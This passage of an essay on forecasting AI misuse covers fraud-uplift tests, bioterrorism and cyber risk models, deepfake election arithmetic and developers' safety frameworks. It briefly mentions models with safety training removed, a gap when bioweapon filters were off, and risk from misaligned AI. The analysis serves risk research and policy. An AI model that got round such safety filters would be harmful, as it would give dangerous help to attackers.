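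The writer then asks what this person would do without the AI tool, and how much that would cost. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen et al., 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, measured this for fraud by asking 14 language models for help with romance scams, impersonating a chief executive and identity theft. In 67.5% of cases the model refused or gave no more information than a basic web search would. Only 5.6% of all answers contained material a criminal could use straight away, but the share was 22.5% for models with their safety training removed. A threat model should therefore assume that criminals will use the least restricted model they can get. The test covered only text, so it didn't measure what a gang gains from cloning voices.

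The **base rate** should count similar events whatever tools people used, and the writer should say whether it covers attempts or only successes. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) shows how much this can matter. The United States has had about eight publicly known ricin incidents this century, or roughly 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year really intend to use it. A forecaster could start from either number, and the second is over 30 times the first.

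**Conditional steps.** The writer should estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier steps have already happened. The writer should also consider how many times the attacker can try, since a step with a 20% chance of working on each attempt has a 67% chance of working at least once in five independent attempts.

**Capability, adoption and harm.** In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 95% chance that a cheap tool will hold a live conversation in a cloned voice by the end of 2027. If it does, they give a 30% chance that at least a tenth of phone scammers will be using it a year later, and if that happens, a 20% chance that total losses to phone scams will rise by half. The chance of all three is 5.7%. A forecaster who writes down each estimate can later find out which was wrong. Forecasters have tended to underestimate the chance that AI will reach a given capability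 and to expect harm too early.

**Ordinary harms.** Before ranking threats, the writer can ask schools, helplines and police forces which complaints they receive most often, then consider how the tool would change each one. The search should include crimes with only one victim per offender, because there may be very many offenders.

**Registering the forecast** requires a date, a probability, a resolution rule and a review date. It also requires a list of events that would bring the review forward, such as a model passing a test early or the price of a tool falling by 90%.

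### A worked example with 60 elections

All the inputs in this example are invented. Suppose somebody attempts a deepfake in 90% of national elections. It reaches many voters uncorrected in 20% of the elections where somebody tries, and its effect outweighs the winning margin in 1% of the elections where it reaches them. The chance that a deepfake decides any one election is

0.90 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.0018, or 0.18%

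If the elections are independent, the chance that it decides at least one of 60 is

1 − (1 − 0.0018)⁶⁰ = 0.10, or about 10%

The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Chance per election | Chance across 60 elections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18% | 10% |
| Attempted in 50% | 0.10% | 6% |
| Attempted in 100% | 0.20% | 11% |
| Uncorrected in 5% | 0.045% | 3% |
| Uncorrected in 50% | 0.45% | 24% |
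| Outweighs the margin in 0.1% | 0.018% | 1% |
| Outweighs the margin in 5% | 0.90% | 42% |

Many early warnings were about whether anyone would make political deepfakes, but the probability of that is already close to 100%, so it makes the least difference to the estimate. The effect on the margin matters most and is the hardest to estimate, so it helps to split it again. If 5% of elections are close enough for a fake to matter, and a fake that reaches voters moves enough votes in a fifth of those, it would change the outcome in 1% of elections. An analyst can estimate the first number from past margins and has to guess only the second.

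The example so far includes elections that a deepfake decides but an ordinary lie would have decided anyway. If a false text story would have had the same effect in three out of four cases, deepfakes add only 0.045% per election, or about 3% across all 60. This reduction seems reasonable given the experiments that found video no more convincing than text.

The assumption that the elections are independent also needs checking, because the same uncertainty about how well deepfakes persuade people affects all 60. Suppose there is a 90% chance that deepfakes never decide elections and a 10% chance that they decide 1.8% of them. The average is still 0.18%, but the chance of at least one decisive deepfake falls from 10% to 7%, while the chance of two or more rises from 0.5% to 3%. An official who prepares for only one would then be underestimating the chance of several.

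For comparison, suppose the 60 elections take place in one year, in countries with 100 million teenagers, and that somebody makes a fake nude of 1% of those teenagers that year. That is a million victims, against an expected 0.108 elections decided by a deepfake. Dividing one by the other gives the rate at which the two harms are equal:

1,000,000 / 0.108 = about 9.3 million

Someone should therefore rank election deepfakes first only if they think one wrongly decided national election is as bad as fake nudes of more than nine million teenagers. The figure rises to 33 million if we count only the harm that AI adds and assume that ordinary lies would have decided three-quarters of the same elections and that offenders could have made a tenth of the nudes without AI. Some people would still rank election deepfakes first, for instance because they expect the wrong winner to end democracy or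 start a war, but they would have to defend that expectation.

A forecaster could register a 3% chance that deepfakes will change the result of at least one of these elections, but would learn very little if they changed none. The forecaster should also register forecasts for the earlier steps. The invented figures imply that researchers will find attempts in about 54 of the 60 elections, and fakes that spread widely without correction in about 11. If researchers find attempts in only 30, the first input is wrong, and the forecaster will know within a year.

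### What a clean record cannot prove

No one has carried out a biological attack that caused an epidemic in the past 50 years. (The 1977 influenza pandemic may have started in a laboratory, but an accident would not count.) Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the lack of biological attacks puts an upper limit on the risk. The limit is quite high. If the chance of an attack is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of 50 years without one is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

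p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058, or about 6% a year

A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of years, which gives the same answer here.

The record rules out a risk of 20% a year, which hardly anyone proposes. It does little to distinguish between the estimates that people disagree over, such as the 0.3% and 1.5% from the survey on language models. The chance of fifty clean years is 86% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 47% if it is 1.5%. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should now give the lower one a 65% probability. The odds in its favour would reach 20 to 1 only after nearly 250 clean years.

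Even that calculation assumes that the risk has stayed the same. If language models changed it in 2025, only about two years of the record apply to the new conditions, and two clean years alone give an upper bound of 78%. Hardly anyone should believe the risk is that high, because the earlier decades still show how few people want to start an epidemic. But they are much weaker evidence of how many could succeed with better help.

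The same limit applies to elections. Sixty elections without a decisive deepfake would give an upper bound of 4.9% per election, which is 27 times the estimate in the worked example. If that estimate were right, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no decisive deepfake in all sixty. A sceptic can therefore cite one quiet election year as good evidence that deepfakes don't often decide elections, but it is almost no evidence against their doing so occasionally.

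### Models that put numbers on misuse

SaferAI, the organisation behind Murray and colleagues' method, wants AI developers to measure risk the way other dangerous industries do. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers' frameworks usually set limits on what a model can do, which leaves it unclear how much harm would follow.

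A companion paper applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected damage of each as

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using past cases and security companies' data. Then they estimate how each factor would change if AI could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two hacking tests. Nine security experts made this second set of estimates for one kind of attack, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Language models playing the part of experts made them for the other kinds, and one human expert checked the models' answers for implausible values.

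AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine cases, and the increase was not consistently larger for beginners than for skilled attackers. The experts disagreed much more about AI's effect on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about its effect on the chance of success. The numbers of attackers and attempts depend on motive and adoption, where past misuse forecasts were also weak. The language models usually predicted smaller increases than the human experts did, so using them to save time may also lower the estimates.

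These risk models account for the base rate and the conditional steps. But they measure harm in dollars, so they would miss most of the harm to a blackmailed child. They also link risk to a test score instead of a date, so someone still has to forecast when AI models will reach that score and how soon criminals will use them.

Righetti's estimate, published by the research organisation GovAI, covers a much narrower threat, which is an individual or a group of up to five people who start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. It multiplies six factors:

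people with the education and money × share who could make a virus × share who could do so outside a laboratory without being stopped × share who try each year × chance that it spreads × deaths if it does

With the tools available at the time, the result was a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year. Righetti then supposed that AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them write a satisfactory plan of attack. The number of capable people rose elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rose only sevenfold, to about 1% a year. The risk rose less because most of the additional people are not trained biologists, and Righetti thinks they are less likely to try.

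The model allows for easier alternatives, at least indirectly. Righetti assumes that of those willing to put in a month's work, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year, plausibly because explosives and other familiar weapons are easier. The model also shows how factors combine. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only the share who try rises, to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. If AI makes an attack easier and news of this inspires more people to try, a forecaster who considered the two effects separately would badly underestimate the risk.

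Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the estimate and made their own. Their median rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, close to Righetti's figures. But they had read a draft of the reasoning first, which probably drew their answers towards it. Some reviewers also disagreed so much that their 90% ranges for the same factor did not overlap.

The estimate has no date because it depends on AI crossing a threshold. The 2025 laboratory trial found no sign of a ten-point rise in success, so the models used in it had probably not crossed that threshold. However, the trial was shorter than the one Righetti has in mind, and most of its participants were undergraduates. Even after AI crosses the threshold, the estimate would be slow to test. The chance of ten years without an epidemic would be 90% if the annual risk were 1%, and 98.5% if it were 0.15%.

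### Describing the people who might do it

Both sets of models need a description of the attacker, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* tries to standardise. It rates an attacker on technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Researchers would choose a profile before testing a model, much as medical researchers register a trial, so that they could not decide afterwards which attackers the results applied to.

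The taxonomy's survey of 12 developers' safety policies, as they stood in April 2026, shows the need for this. Magic's policy described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Amazon's policy on biological and similar weapons mentioned only "a non-subject matter expert". Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker for either those weapons or hacking.

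The six attributes describe what attackers can do but not what they want, so the taxonomy completes only half of the first step. It also covers only hacking and weapons of mass destruction. A schoolboy with an undressing app would probably get the lowest rating on all six attributes. Those ratings would be accurate, but they would make one of the most common types of offender look like the least important.

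### What developers' safety frameworks include

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is fairly clear about who the attackers are. They include people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, and teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. The company must publish a report every three to six months on each threat model, the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk.

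The policy does not require the company to give that risk as a number. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can tell that the estimate rose, but not whether it doubled or increased a hundredfold. Each report must also review the period since the last one, including changed safeguards, missed goals and decisions to use new models inside the company. The list does not include checking whether earlier risk estimates were accurate, which would be useful and take little work to add.

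The August report also shows why a threat model should include the chance that a safeguard is switched off. The company has filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in those filters that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. As an example with invented percentages, suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests when it is running but does not run on 5% of traffic. Nearly 6% of dangerous requests will get through instead of 1%, and more if attackers find the gap. There is no suggestion that the contractors were trying to build weapons, but a threat model that assumed the filters were always on would have been wrong for 11 months.

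OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to estimating both the probability and the severity of harm from hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, but it gives no probabilities. For biological and chemical weapons, it compares a beginner who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. The fixed date helps because a company that compared each model with the previous one could approve ten small increases without noticing the total. But older models already provide some of what a new model adds to the 2021 tools, so withholding the new one would prevent less harm than the comparison suggests.

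The framework's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. This threshold suits epidemics and attacks on power grids, but fraud and sexual abuse consist of many small incidents. Even the total AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025 came to less than $1 billion.

OpenAI's other framework has a similar filter. The company tracks a danger there only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in that framework and said it would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring. The record on elections gives this decision some support, since monitoring has caught real influence campaigns and propagandists have seldom lacked persuasive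 ability. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that the old framework had covered a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. Past elections cannot show whether such a model is possible, so the company still has reason to test for it. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote partly to meet European rules, lists manipulation again but calls its approach "exploratory".

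Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also covers severe risks and relies on capability levels. Its April 2026 version added an earlier set of levels, which trigger an assessment when a risk becomes significant, before it becomes critical, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This is a sensible way to bring a review forward when AI improves faster than expected.

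The table compares these approaches with the seven steps.

| Step | SaferAI's cyber models | GovAI's estimate | Actor taxonomy | Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and gain | Actors and how many | Actors and how many would try | Abilities, no motives | Actors for some threats |
| Cheaper ways | Compared with little or no AI | Easier weapons, indirectly | No | OpenAI compares with 2021 tools |
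| Base rate | Yes | Yes | No | No figures in the frameworks |
| Conditional steps | Yes | Yes | No | In part |
| Capability, adoption, harm | All three, without dates | All three, without dates | No | Mostly capability |
| Ordinary harms | Only as money | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Mostly left to other policies |
| Forecast and review | Numbers, no dates | Numbers, no dates | Actors chosen in advance | Reviews, with Anthropic's ratings in words |

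Most of the gaps are in the last two rows. The narrow scope is often deliberate, and developers do work on ordinary misuse elsewhere. For example, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes scams, surveillance and influence campaigns that its staff disrupted over eight months. But case studies of misuse that Anthropic caught don't provide an estimate of how much remains, and Anthropic requires such an estimate for catastrophes.

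### Should people discount dramatic threats?

People who work on catastrophic risks have a strong reply to anyone who discounts their warnings because of the forecasting record on elections. Even a heavily discounted risk can justify a lot of spending, and Shah and colleagues favour preparing for severe harms before they look likely. Righetti values the extra 12,000 expected deaths a year in the AI scenario at about $100 billion. Someone who thought this figure ten times too high should still be willing to pay up to $10 billion a year to remove the extra risk.

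Another objection is that AI is changing too fast for old base rates to be much use. AI hacking had no documented cases for years, and then it spread within months. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments may create false confidence by assuming that people can't make biological weapons without hands-on experience. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. His case is weak evidence about growing viruses, but it shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work.

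Critics such as Raza and Leitenberg take the other side. Raza thinks concern about political deepfakes took research away from fake nudes and phone scams, and Leitenberg compared spending on bioterrorism with deaths from hospital infections. Their best argument is that work on a threat can keep its funding indefinitely if nobody checks the forecasts behind it. A school programme that fails to reduce abuse may lose its budget, but a programme against an attack that has never happened can't visibly fail. Multiplying probability by severity makes this worse, because anyone can justify work on a very unlikely attack by imagining more deaths. In the historical data Righetti uses, much of the average death toll of an epidemic comes from a small chance of one that kills over 100 million people, so the part of the estimate that matters most is also the hardest to check.

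The record supports discounting forecasts that skip the questions about motive, substitutes and base rates, but not discounting every dramatic forecast equally. A warning deserves more weight if it names the barrier that has stopped attackers so far and shows that it is falling. Warnings about AI hacking met that standard as models improved on hacking tests, but warnings about election deepfakes did not.

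### Separate budgets

Part of the dispute arises because people put both kinds of harm on one list. Righetti's AI epidemic scenario has a median of 14,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. Suppose an agency ranks it against an everyday harm that it values, with much more confidence, at 20,000 deaths a year. The everyday harm ranks first if the agency uses the median, but the epidemic ranks first if it uses 21,000 instead. An agency that funds only the top item would move its whole budget because of a disagreement far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

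Separate budgets would prevent that. An agency with 100 staff might assign 40 to rare catastrophes and 60 to common harms, and neither group could take the other's staff after an alarming headline or a quiet year. The agency would then judge each group's work by evidence that suits it. The first group could show that a barrier had become harder to cross, for example because suppliers of synthetic DNA refused more test orders from fake customers. The second would have to show that fewer people were losing money or finding fake nudes of themselves.

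How to divide the 100 staff still depends on how much people care about small chances of enormous harm. They could make that decision openly every few years and agree beforehand on what would change it, such as a laboratory trial in which AI doubled beginners' success. They should also consider how much work each problem already gets. Another researcher would probably achieve more on fake nudes than on fake videos of public figures, which most of the papers already cover. Work that helps with both kinds of harm, such as patching software against ransomware gangs and foreign governments, should count toward both budgets.

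### How the correction can go wrong

The most likely mistake is to correct too much. Suppose a forecaster saw how the election warnings turned out and divided every alarming probability by ten. A 50% forecast that criminals would use AI for most of a break-in would have become 5%. Once this happened, the forecast's Brier score would have been 0.90 instead of 0.25, which is much worse.

Breaking a threat into steps can also make it look too unlikely. If six steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 53%, but a cautious analyst who puts each step at 80% gets 26%. The analyst may also have described only one of several routes attackers could take, or forgotten that attackers can learn from failure. A useful check is to estimate the whole risk directly too, preferably with a different analyst, and to investigate any large difference between the two estimates.

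There are also too few cases to support a precise correction. Forecasters misjudged the scale of harm for five technologies, overestimating it for four and underestimating it for fake sexual images. Based on five cases, the true share of overestimates could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Lowering every estimate because of the four overestimates would have made the estimate for fake sexual images even less accurate.

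Numbers can also look more certain than they are. In the election example, the chance of a decisive deepfake across 60 elections is 0.15% if all three inputs take the lowest values in the table, and 78% if they all take the highest. The inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but that range is still too wide to justify reporting the answer as 10.2%. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers from their cyber models for decisions, and publish them so that experts can see where they disagree. A range such as "0.02% to 1.4% a year" is more useful for that purpose than a single figure, and much more useful than "low".

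Forecasters can test the correction the way they test any other forecast. They should record their estimates before and after working through the steps, then compare the two sets of Brier scores once enough forecasts have resolved. If the original estimates were more accurate, they should change the procedure or stop using it.
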